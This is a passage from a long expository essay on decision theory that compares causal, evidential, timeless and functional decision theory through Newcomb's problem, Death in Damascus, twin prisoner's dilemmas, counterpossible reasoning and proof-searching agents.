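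Soares and Fallenstein think this advice is right for a programmer who can alter one of the programs after the copying but before the game. She should make it defect, because her change won't reach the other copy. They think the advice is wrong if she is writing the program that will then play against its own copy, in which case she should make it cooperate. They add that exact copies aren't needed. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as you 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal theorist accepts these averages but denies that they bear on the choice, for the same reason that one-boxers' greater wealth didn't persuade her.

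### Does dominance settle it?

The agent's best argument for taking both boxes barely depends on the arithmetic. She can't change what is in box B, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. An act *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world, and choosing a dominated act seems to give something up for nothing.

Kment gives a second argument, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent could see inside box B. She would take both boxes whether she saw the million or nothing. She therefore already knows what she would do with more information, and it seems she should do it now. A friend who could see the contents and wished her well would also want her to take both boxes.

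Gallow sharpens this with a case that removes the extra $1,000. You choose between a left and a right box, which always contain the same amount. A predictor you are certain was accurate put $100 in each if he predicted that you would take the left box, and $10 in each if he predicted the right. Under EDT, the left box is worth $90 more, so an evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take it. A friend who can see $100 in both boxes knows that the agent gains nothing by paying. Gallow thinks that the pull towards the left box comes from an illusion of control. Your estimate of the money rises as you lean left and falls as you lean right. You control that estimate, in a sense, and it is easy to mistake this for control over the money.

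The evidentialist can answer that nobody in this story ever takes the right box and finds $100 in it, because the predictor is accurate. The friend imagines this happening by holding the contents fixed while she varies the choice, and whether she should hold them fixed is what the two sides dispute.

Arguments from dominance also depend on how one draws the columns. The student who decided not to study went wrong because studying affects whether she ends up in the "pass" column or the "fail" column. CDT's remedy is to allow only columns that the act can't influence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so the causal notion can't be used as neutral ground. An evidentialist could instead require columns that are equally probable whichever act she supposes. "Full" and "empty" fail that test, but "the predictor was right" and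 "the predictor was wrong" pass it:

| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. If the predictor can't be wrong, the right-hand column disappears and taking one box dominates. So each side can follow the rule "never choose a dominated act" by its own standards. The causal theorist's use of the rule rests on the claim that we should hold the contents of the box fixed. Many people find that claim compelling on its own, but she has to defend it directly. Some two-boxers have given up the dominance principle altogether. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018) presents counterexamples to causal dominance and then gives what it calls a better argument for taking both boxes.

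### Where to cut

Pearl's operation has to cut the causal graph at a particular node, and Soares and Fallenstein complain that CDT doesn't specify which one. An accurate model of a machine contains a great many transistors, and the agent's action arises from what they do rather than appearing as a basic item in the model. Someone can draw a boundary around some of the transistors and label the result "the agent's action", but this becomes hard if, say, the agent spreads itself over several computers.

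Where the modeller cuts the graph matters because an intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged. Suppose a program has to do far more computing to arrive at "off" than to arrive at "on", and heavy computing overheats its processor. If she cuts the graph just before the output, "on" and "off" both follow the same amount of computing, so the model misses the damage that reaching "off" would do. If she cuts further back, she must specify by hand how a long calculation would have gone differently. Soares and Fallenstein thought graphical models could probably handle such cases, but that it was not yet obvious how. The objection is only that CDT is incomplete. A philosopher asking which of two acts is rational can take the acts as given, but a programmer can't if she wants the machine to build its own model.

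The twins raise a worse problem. When CDT cuts the arrow into one program's act and switches it from "defect" to "cooperate", it leaves the other program's act alone. Yet two copies of a deterministic program can't give different outputs on the same input. CDT is evaluating the act in a situation that could not arise, and it ignores a constraint that comes from logic and not from causes. (FDT instead intervenes on the computation that the two programs share.)

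### Acting otherwise in a deterministic world

The same kind of impossibility troubles human choosers if the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the universe's first state together settle everything that happens. Gallow lists three things that all sound true of someone who might have chosen differently:

- No law of nature would have been broken.
- The universe would have begun in the same way.
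- Something would have been different.

The same laws and the same beginning lead to the same choice, so no possible world can have both and a different choice. Lewis let the laws differ. On his account, the nearest world in which you act otherwise matches ours until about the time of the act, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, lets your choice diverge. Others, including the philosopher Cian Dorr, keep the laws and let the whole past differ, perhaps only slightly.

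Arif Ahmed devised bets that embarrass CDT on either account. Gallow's version of one offers these payoffs:

| | The laws are never broken | The laws are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A pays $10 if the laws of nature hold and nothing if they are broken. Bet B pays $1 if they hold and $11 if they are broken. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken, so you should clearly take A. But on Lewis's account, taking the bet you don't take would have required a miracle, which breaks the laws. If you are going to take A, you will get $10, but B would have paid $11. If you are going to take B, you will get $1, and A would have paid nothing. B looks better in both cases, so CDT recommends B. Theorists who let the past vary avoid this mistake, but they make the same one in a second bet, where the same payoffs depend on how the universe began.

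Some philosophers doubt that these are genuine decisions, or that anyone's judgement about such strange cases is worth much. A third answer is to change the theory. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) describes Simone, who is 99% confident of some proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that if the proposition is true, the laws of nature guarantee that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, though the only outcome of betting that the laws allow is losing $10. Sandgren and Williamson tell her to rule out any outcome that she knows would break the laws, rescale her probabilities over the remaining outcomes, and then apply CDT as usual. The bet is now worth −$10, so she refuses it. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem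 doesn't change, because the agent there doesn't know of any particular outcome that it would break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether a prophecy should also be a reason to rule out an outcome, which is awkward because a perfect predictor is much like a prophet.

Kment makes a deeper change. He holds fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and has the agent assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. It follows that she should average the assessments of EDT and CDT, weighting EDT by her confidence that those facts determine her act and CDT by her confidence that they don't. This gets the bets right, but it departs from ordinary CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, so Kment accepts that he must restrict the dominance principle. For a program that knows it is deterministic, the proposal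 seems to amount to plain conditioning, which would give the program the same problem as the agent that pays for good news about termites.

Gallow keeps all three claims on his list and rejects the principle that makes them clash, which is that if two things would have been so, whatever necessarily follows from them would also have been so. He evaluates counterfactuals in causal models instead of possible worlds. In a model of the bet, no arrow runs from the choice to the laws, so an intervention on the choice leaves the laws unbroken, and A is the better choice by $10 to $1. The altered model is useful even though no complete world matches it while also having the actual laws and beginning.

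Allowing this fits the idea that a hypothetical is scratch work and not a belief. But Gallow admits that writing down a model proves nothing, since anyone can draw one in which an election depends on whether he cut his toenails. The view needs an account of which models are correct, and Gallow supplies a theory of causal influence to provide it. A machine would then have to answer the hard question of what influences what before it could use the method.

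Philosophers might also stop expecting English to settle which "if" to use. The philosopher Andrew Bacon proposes that a conditional's role in valuing options makes it the one suited to deliberation. On this approach, Ahmed's bets help identify the right conditional, because any reading that makes B look better than A is the wrong one. The approach helps less with Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about the value of the options, because a conditional chosen to fit one side's valuations can't be evidence for them.

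### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's estimate of *p* may shift as she makes up her mind, but the advice doesn't change. Gibbard and Harper described a case where it does change. In Levinstein and Soares's version, you are in Damascus and Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or flee to Aleppo for $1. You will die if Death goes to the city you are in and live otherwise, and living is worth $1,000 to you. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting where you would be, he is never wrong, and he can't change his mind.

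Suppose you are 90% sure that you will stay, and therefore 90% sure that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so fleeing is the better choice under CDT. But as you become confident that you will flee, you become confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying becomes the better choice.

Joyce answers that you shouldn't act on the first calculation, because its result is evidence about what you will do. He thinks you should take that evidence into account and recalculate until nothing changes. If you shift your confidence gradually, you end up with a 50.05% probability of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing, where each option is worth $499.50. Joyce then permits either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar view, thinks that at this point CDT determines only what you should believe, not what you should do.

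The figure of $499.50 is peculiar because the calculation puts your chance of survival at about one half, although you know for certain that you will die. If you flee, you still die and also lose a dollar. A committed two-boxer's calculation, by contrast, gives a fair forecast of what she will take home.

Ahmed turned this mismatch into an objection. Fleeing is now free, but someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. You can flip it to pick your city, and Death can't predict how it lands. Buying the coin gives you a 50% chance of living, and without it you have none. Yet under CDT you shouldn't buy it, because whatever you believe about Death's location, at least one of the cities looks worth $500 or more, and buying the coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even firm defenders of CDT would pass up the coin in practice.

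They then add a mountain. You can go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus brings a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, which leaves $500 after the cost of the climb:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
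| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death will be wherever you go, so you get nothing in either city and 500 on the mountain. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing the mountain. But climbing is worse than going to either city in every column, so causal dominance rules it out.

A convinced two-boxer may see little new in this. She already rejects one-boxing, a dominated act that tends to leave people richer, and she can say that a climber who met Death on the summit would have lived if she had stayed at home. But the case does rule out one defense of CDT. When CDT's recommendation shifts between Damascus and Aleppo, its defenders can disagree about how the agent should decide, and hope that a better account of deliberation will solve the problem. No such account can make CDT recommend the mountain, because CDT ranks the climb below both cities whatever the agent believes about where Death is.

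## "If I did X" read as the output of a decision function

An agent in Damascus who follows CDT imagines being in Aleppo while Death stays in Damascus, even though Death chose his city by predicting hers. She imagines this because she changes only her own location, not what determined it. If she changed whatever determines both her choice and Death's prediction, she would imagine Death in Aleppo too.

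Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, asked what an agent should alter when it imagines acting differently, and found at least three candidates: the act, the physical circuitry that turns perceptions into acts, and the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs. In each case the agent uses Pearl's method of disconnecting the variable from its causes and setting its value directly. The table shows the results in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has scanned the agent's brain, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a distant program that runs the same algorithm but hasn't scanned the agent.

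| What the agent alters | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Her circuitry | Takes only box B | Defects |
| The output of her algorithm | Takes only box B | Cooperates |

A CDT agent evaluates "if I did X" by imagining a change to her act. An agent who instead imagines a change to her circuitry reasons that it would have caused both a different act and a different scan, so she takes one box. But her circuitry has no causal effect on the distant program, so she defects against it. An agent who imagines a change to her algorithm's output expects the same change wherever the algorithm runs, so she cooperates.

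Wolfgang Spohn defended one-boxing in 2012 with an argument similar to the second answer. He kept causal decision theory but added to the model the beliefs, desires and intentions that bring about the act, so that they could be a common cause of the act and the prediction. Yudkowsky gave the third answer.

### A variable for the answer to a sum

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it controlled the result of the computation it is running, including wherever else that computation is copied or simulated (summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, 2009). To follow this rule, an agent needs a model in which the output of a computation is a variable. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) argues that we need such variables even when nobody is making a decision.

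Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both transistor by transistor, so you know their complete starting states, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. Because you know the starting states and no signal can pass between the calculators in time, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. The chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay 10 cents for it, because you know the displays will match.

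The usual rules fail here because you are uncertain about arithmetic, and you can know everything about the calculators' transistors without having worked out the product. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a variable for the product, with arrows to both calculators' displays. Some readers of Salamon's post disliked such "Platonic" computations, and one compared them to phlogiston. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that computations exist in a realm of their own. Fundamental physics has no object called "calculator" either, but a causal graph with a node for one makes good predictions.

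He then treats the agent's decision in the same way. Her method of deciding, applied to her exact beliefs and the problem she faces, has one fixed result, which she doesn't yet know. She represents that result as a variable, with arrows to her own act and to the prediction of anyone who has modelled her accurately, and she intervenes on that variable. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* counts both her act and the predictor's earlier act as descendants of the computation, so both change when she imagines a different output.

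All but one of the outputs a TDT agent considers are logically impossible, because a fixed computation has only one result. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that the agent doesn't yet know which of her imagined worlds are impossible. He argues that a causal agent facing a perfect predictor, by contrast, imagines a world where the predictor is wrong, which she already knows can't occur.

Yudkowsky also proposes a test in which a causal agent who expects box B to be empty takes only that box once, out of curiosity, to see whether she gets nothing. A good predictor would have foreseen her curiosity and filled the box. He has the causal theorist reply that the right experiment is instead for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the "one box" button for her. She would then get nothing. Each experiment would confirm the prediction of the side that proposed it, so the test can't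 settle which "if" an agent should use.

### Subjunctive dependence and the formula

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the idea of intervening on a computation and names the relation between the agent and her predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, however far away it is. The calculators needn't share a history, because humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic separately would still build machines that agree. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise describes the results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

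Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

An agent following FDT imagines her decision function having a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as:

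FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) ]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value. argmaxₐ picks the action *a* that makes the expression after it largest. The CDT formula replaces the last part with do(Act = a), which sets a variable for the physical act.

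"FDT" has a different meaning on each side, although its repetition looks circular. On the left it is the procedure the agent is running, and on the right, inside quotation marks, it is the name of a variable in her model that represents the procedure's result. She can use the name without knowing the value, as a student can write "let *n* be the answer" before finding *n*. The name also refers to P and G, so the model has to contain a description of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene published a theorem in 1938 that makes this possible. It shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate representation of itself and can work with it, a technique called quining.

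In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the function's output to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to box B. The agent calculates as follows:

1. She sets the output to "one box". Box B is then full with probability 0.99, which makes the expected value $990,000.
2. She sets the output to "both boxes". Box B is now full with probability 0.01, and the expected value falls to $11,000.
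3. She returns the output with the higher value, "one box".

EDT gives the same two figures, but it differs from FDT on the smoking lesion. Neither the lesion nor the cancer depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so FDT's graph has no arrow from the function to either. The chance of cancer is the same in both hypotheticals, and the FDT agent smokes.

Once the agent has calculated that she should take only box B in Newcomb's problem, she is about 99% sure that the box is full. Under FDT, she still has no reason to switch to both boxes, because she evaluates the switch by imagining that her function outputs "both boxes", and in that hypothetical box B is probably empty. For Jeffrey, one-boxing was unratifiable because an agent who is confident that box B is full expects to do better by taking both. When the FDT agent imagines a different decision, she also imagines that an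 accurate prediction of it would have been different. This doesn't require her to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

The variable's name includes the observation x, so an agent who sees something different intervenes on a different variable. This leads to FDT's most disputed advice, such as taking a box that visibly contains a live bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) uses this case against FDT.

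### The missing operator

An agent that could suppose logical statements true or false would not need the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an operator called "true" that does this. An agent could use it to ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are statements about prime numbers), or how full box B would be if the function's output were "both boxes". They admit it isn't clear how to define the operator. They use Pearl's do instead, and require someone to supply a graph showing how changing each logical variable would affect everything else.

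CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl explained how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment. No one has done the same for logical dependence. One obstacle is that an experimenter can't change the value of 678 × 987 to see what happens, as she could by turning off a heater. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a method perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that graphs like Pearl's can represent logical dependence satisfactorily. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried one method based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs.

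TDT had the same gap. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky lists things he could not yet put into a graph, including computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them. The second kind matters a great deal, since people predict their friends' choices without running copies of their friends' brains. Yudkowsky answers that causal decision theorists also take their counterfactuals for granted, like "mana from heaven". That complaint is fair against a theory that starts from a ready-made list of counterfactuals, but it has less force against Pearl's version.

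In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger quotes Soares's recollection that Wei Dai, who liked the general approach, declined to co-author the FDT paper partly because he didn't want to use a graph. Dai hoped to get the right hypotheticals by conditioning, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this option in a footnote, but they had no definition of a probability conditional on a false logical sentence.

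The calculation for Newcomb's problem therefore shows what FDT recommends once someone has drawn an arrow from the function to the prediction. In a philosopher's example, the reader draws the arrow after being told that the predictor is accurate, but a machine following FDT would have to find that connection by itself.

### Supposing the impossible

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He complains that there are no good models for supposing an impossible proposition, and that their paper says almost nothing about how to do it.

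Mathematicians sometimes reason from false assumptions, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by assuming that there is one. They accept whatever follows from the assumption, including a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's hypotheticals worked this way, falsely supposing that the function's output is "both boxes" would imply that box B is empty, but it would also imply that the box contains a million dollars, along with every other claim.

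Schwarz also doubts that the agent's degrees of belief would still be probabilities after she supposes this. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which together imply that her function does *not* have the output she is supposing. But the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of some premises to be certain of what they imply. If her revised degrees of belief break those laws, Joyce's theorem doesn't apply to them, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that it covers FDT.

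Schwarz also worries about how much the supposition changes. "If I had struck the match" concerns one event at one time, but a function has the same output wherever and whenever anyone computes it. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he should have children, although he already exists and will be worse off for it. It is also unclear whether the function's outputs for other problems stay fixed when the agent supposes a different output for this one. If they don't, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

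Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether an unsettled conjecture is false, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow class of such questions, mostly about how predictions of her would change. The comparison only partly helps, because the mathematician is estimating whether the conjecture is false, while the agent has to work out what would happen if her function gave an output that she may already be nearly sure it doesn't give.

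Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the agent can avoid the impossibility by imagining that she uses a different function. The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so in the imagined case she gets the million only if the predictor treats the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which could be true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, builds on this by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function". Suppose the winning lottery ticket has the number 7. The number 7 couldn't have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different ticket could have won. Likewise, a particular function couldn't have had a different output, but the agent could have had a different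 function. If "my decision function" means whichever function she would have had, then she is supposing something possible. A predictor who studied her would have studied that other function, so the million would still be in the box. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough for Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, and that it suits people better, since few of us know what function we run.

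On this reading, however, the agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma, just as she did when she altered her circuitry in Salamon's scheme. If she had had a different decision function, a distant program that nobody copied from her would presumably have kept its own. To cooperate with distant copies, she has to suppose instead that the function they share had a different output, which is impossible unless the function really has that output.

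Kocurek also accepts that counterpossibles arise again for an artificial agent that can read its own source code and is certain, whatever it supposes, that it would still be running that code. MIRI had such agents in mind. Kocurek answers that philosophers already have several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others add mathematical facts to causal models as extra nodes. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat a counterpossible as a change in how we interpret our words, so supposing "A and not A" means trying out another meaning for "not" or "and".

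Kocurek can therefore answer the worry about probabilities. The "not" in the agent's thoughts can shift its meaning under the supposition, while the "not" that a theorist uses to state the laws of probability keeps its usual meaning. The agent can then be certain of something she would express as a contradiction, while her degrees of belief, as the theorist describes them, still obey the laws. This removes the formal obstacle, but the agent still has no way to choose among the many possible reinterpretations, so she can't work out what is in box B. Kocurek grants that the problem "lingers" in this form. One suggestion is that artificial agents could use ordinary machine learning to find which graphs or rankings work best in typical scenarios. But MIRI wanted a theory largely because it distrusted methods proven only in such scenarios.

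### Which systems compute the same function?

Even with a perfect account of counterpossibles, the agent would still need to know where in the world her function is running. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that there is often no fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign machine might add the numbers and then reverse the sign, or it might compute exactly what ours does, with the minus sign meaning "positive" where it comes from. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves makes one description correct. If the same is true of an agent and her predictor, whether FDT recommends taking one box depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

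For the calculators, it doesn't matter whether we call the two computations the same. Either way, both displays would have been different if the sum had come out differently, and subjunctive dependence needs only that connection. Yudkowsky had already allowed this in TDT, where computations whose outputs must match can share a node.

The answer doesn't address MacAskill's broader point. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to steps of a calculation, and many such mappings exist for a complicated enough object. Under one of them, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to the boxes. FDT still needs a way to exclude such accidental matches, as do people who think that consciousness depends on computation.

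MacAskill also points out that a predictor may not model the agent. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders accept this. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

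I think that is too quick.

A defender of FDT might reply this way, with some justification. An English agent who takes only box B still finds it empty, and a Scot who takes both boxes gets the million and the extra $1,000. Among people of the same nationality, those who take both boxes do better, as smokers do in the lesion problem.

Cases between the two extremes are harder. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that inclines people to take one box and also fills the box through some blind mechanism. FDT treats this like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. He then replaces the mechanism with a simple creature that fills the box if it finds the condition, and makes the creature gradually more intelligent until it is a full predictor. At some point FDT's advice switches to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

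But any theory that compares expected values switches its advice at some threshold. CDT does so as an agent becomes more confident that her act causes some benefit. Likewise, suppose an FDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the creature models her perfectly, and that otherwise the contents of box B don't depend on her decision function. Outputting "one box" then adds 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to the expected contents of box B and costs her $1,000, so she takes one box. Below 0.1% she takes both. The switch is therefore unsurprising, provided that "it models her" is clear enough to have a probability.

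Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy raised the same difficulty about ordinary people. Demski had said that you control the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" you. Beckstead asked how he would estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his candidate gets when he votes for her, beyond the standard answer of one. Demski replied that he would look at how strongly Beckstead's decision correlates with other people's, and how much that correlation changes if you forget some of what you know. He added that this would seldom change anyone's decision to vote, because if such reasoning plays a large part in your choice, few other voters are choosing as you do.

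A reader of the exchange proposed a small election to work this out, with ten voters and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of voting for your candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If you vote for her, you should become 60% confident that the electorate favours her, and each other voter's chance of supporting her becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If you vote for her rival, that chance becomes 48%. Across the nine other voters, the difference is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 votes. Counting your own vote, her expected total is 1.36 votes higher given that you vote for her rather than her rival.

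But this is the evidential calculation, as Demski said of his method. The votes in the example are correlated because something unknown affects the whole electorate, much as the lesion affects both smoking and cancer. The example doesn't imply that the other voters compute your decision function, and if they don't, FDT should ignore the extra 0.36. Counting only the voters who do share it would require a measure of partial resemblance between decision functions, which Demski's answer doesn't supply.

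### Deterministic twins

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took part in the same conversation, describes a case that avoids these doubts about resemblance. You are a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it so far away that no signal could pass between you in time, and give both of you the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself. Whatever you do, your copy does too, so you end up with $1,000,000 if you send the money and $1,000 if you don't.

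CDT recommends taking the $1,000, because your choice has no effect on your copy's. Carlsmith finds this crazy. He imagines that you and your copy each have a whiteboard. If you want a sentence to appear on your copy's board, light-years away, you only have to write it on your own. He says you "control" what your copy writes.

Carlsmith argues that you can control what your copy does without changing anything where it is. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's program and inputs already settled what you would both do, and nothing you do on Friday alters Monday. But in a deterministic world the past also settles whether we eat a sandwich this afternoon, and most of us still think we control that. Carlsmith argues that if a settled future is compatible with control, a settled fact about your copy can be too. In both cases, your decision settles which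 fact it was all along.

A causal theorist can answthat we control the sandwich by causing it, and that without causation "control" just means correlation. The control is also mutual, since your copy controls your whiteboard exactly as much as you control your copy's. Still, the case rules out one defence of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that causal agents also imagine impossible things, because they imagine changing their act without changing the decision function that produces it. Schwarz replied that someone who imagines taking one box can imagine her function producing that choice and the predictor being wrong. That reply doesn't work for exact deterministic twins, because they can't choose differently from each other.

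The twins case is a much better argument against CDT than for FDT, because EDT also recommends sending the money. Carlsmith thinks many philosophers dismiss EDT too quickly, and he isn't sure what should replace CDT. Garrabrant thought the central idea of the FDT paper was a change in what the agent takes herself to be, from "I am a physical object" to "I am an algorithm". That change explains why the two whiteboards match when the twins are exact copies.

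Carlsmith would still cooperate with an imperfect copy, even one with a different-coloured hat or different goals, as long as its choice is strongly correlated with his, but he feels less in control of what it does. An exact copy matches you even when you write nonsense on your whiteboard on a whim, while a near copy may match you only when you both have the same strong reason to act. It could send the million when you do and still write something quite different on its whiteboard.

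## "If I did X" read as a fact that can be proved

FDT needs a graph of everything that depends on the agent's decision function, and nobody has explained how a machine should construct it. A program might not need the graph if it can read its own source code and the code of the world around it. For each possible output X, it could look for a proof that if its output is X, then the result is Y, and then pick the output with the best proved result.

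The "if" in such a proof is the *material conditional* of formal logic, written A → B. It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Its meaning is therefore exact, and a computer can check a proof about it line by line. The conditional is only about the actual world, so nobody has to imagine a different one.

That is also its weakness, because A → B is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The heater program from earlier returns "on" at 12 degrees, so "if it returns *off* at 12 degrees, the room stays cold" and "if it returns *off* at 12 degrees, the room fills with gold" are both true.

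### An agent that searches for proofs

In *Two Attempts*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that decides in this way. The world is a program that contains the agent and returns an outcome. The agent has the source code of both, and it reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program outputs, and even about what PA proves. The agent works like this:

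1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and starts with the best.
2. For each action, it checks whether PA proves "the agent takes this action → the world returns this outcome".
3. If there is such a proof, it takes that action and stops.
4. If there is none for any action, it moves to the next outcome and checks again.

If the list runs out, it takes the alphabetically first action. No real computer can always carry out the second step, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a proof exists. This is acceptable because they want to define the best action, not build something that finds it.

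Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. It first looks for a way to get 3, which would require it to defect while its twin cooperates. The twin always does the same as the agent, so neither action provably leads to 3. The agent then looks for a way to get 2. PA can prove from the code that if the agent cooperates, its twin does too and each gets 2, so the agent cooperates.

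The agent did not need to be told that its opponent was a copy. Even if the twin's code were in another programming language, or deliberately scrambled, a longer proof could show that the two outputs match. This partly solves the problem of finding where one's decision function is running, but only when a definite proof exists. If the opponent copies the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, no action guarantees a particular outcome, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

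Being good at proofs can also hurt an agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who worked on these agents, a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent works this out and writes 1, the best reply to a 9. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less. Every conditional the agent proved was true, but the person wrote 9 because of the agent's reputation as a predictor.

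### When the "if" part is false

The procedure has a more basic problem when it is used to evaluate a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs "Low". PA can prove that the program doesn't output "Med", so PA can also prove "it outputs Med → the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

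The procedure doesn't make this mistake about itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take some action. PA would then also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would take it unless it had already found another action that provably leads there. But if the agent took the action, PA would have proved something false. So if PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent can't end up taking a bad action this way.

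The agent has this protection because it searches for the best outcomes first. Agents that search differently can reject a good action because of reasoning that relies on a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose PA can prove □S → S, where □S means "PA proves S". Löb's theorem is that PA can then prove S itself.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves S, then S" for every S, including false ones, which they expect PA never to prove. But PA itself can prove this if-then statement only when it can also prove S.

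The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then S". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence.

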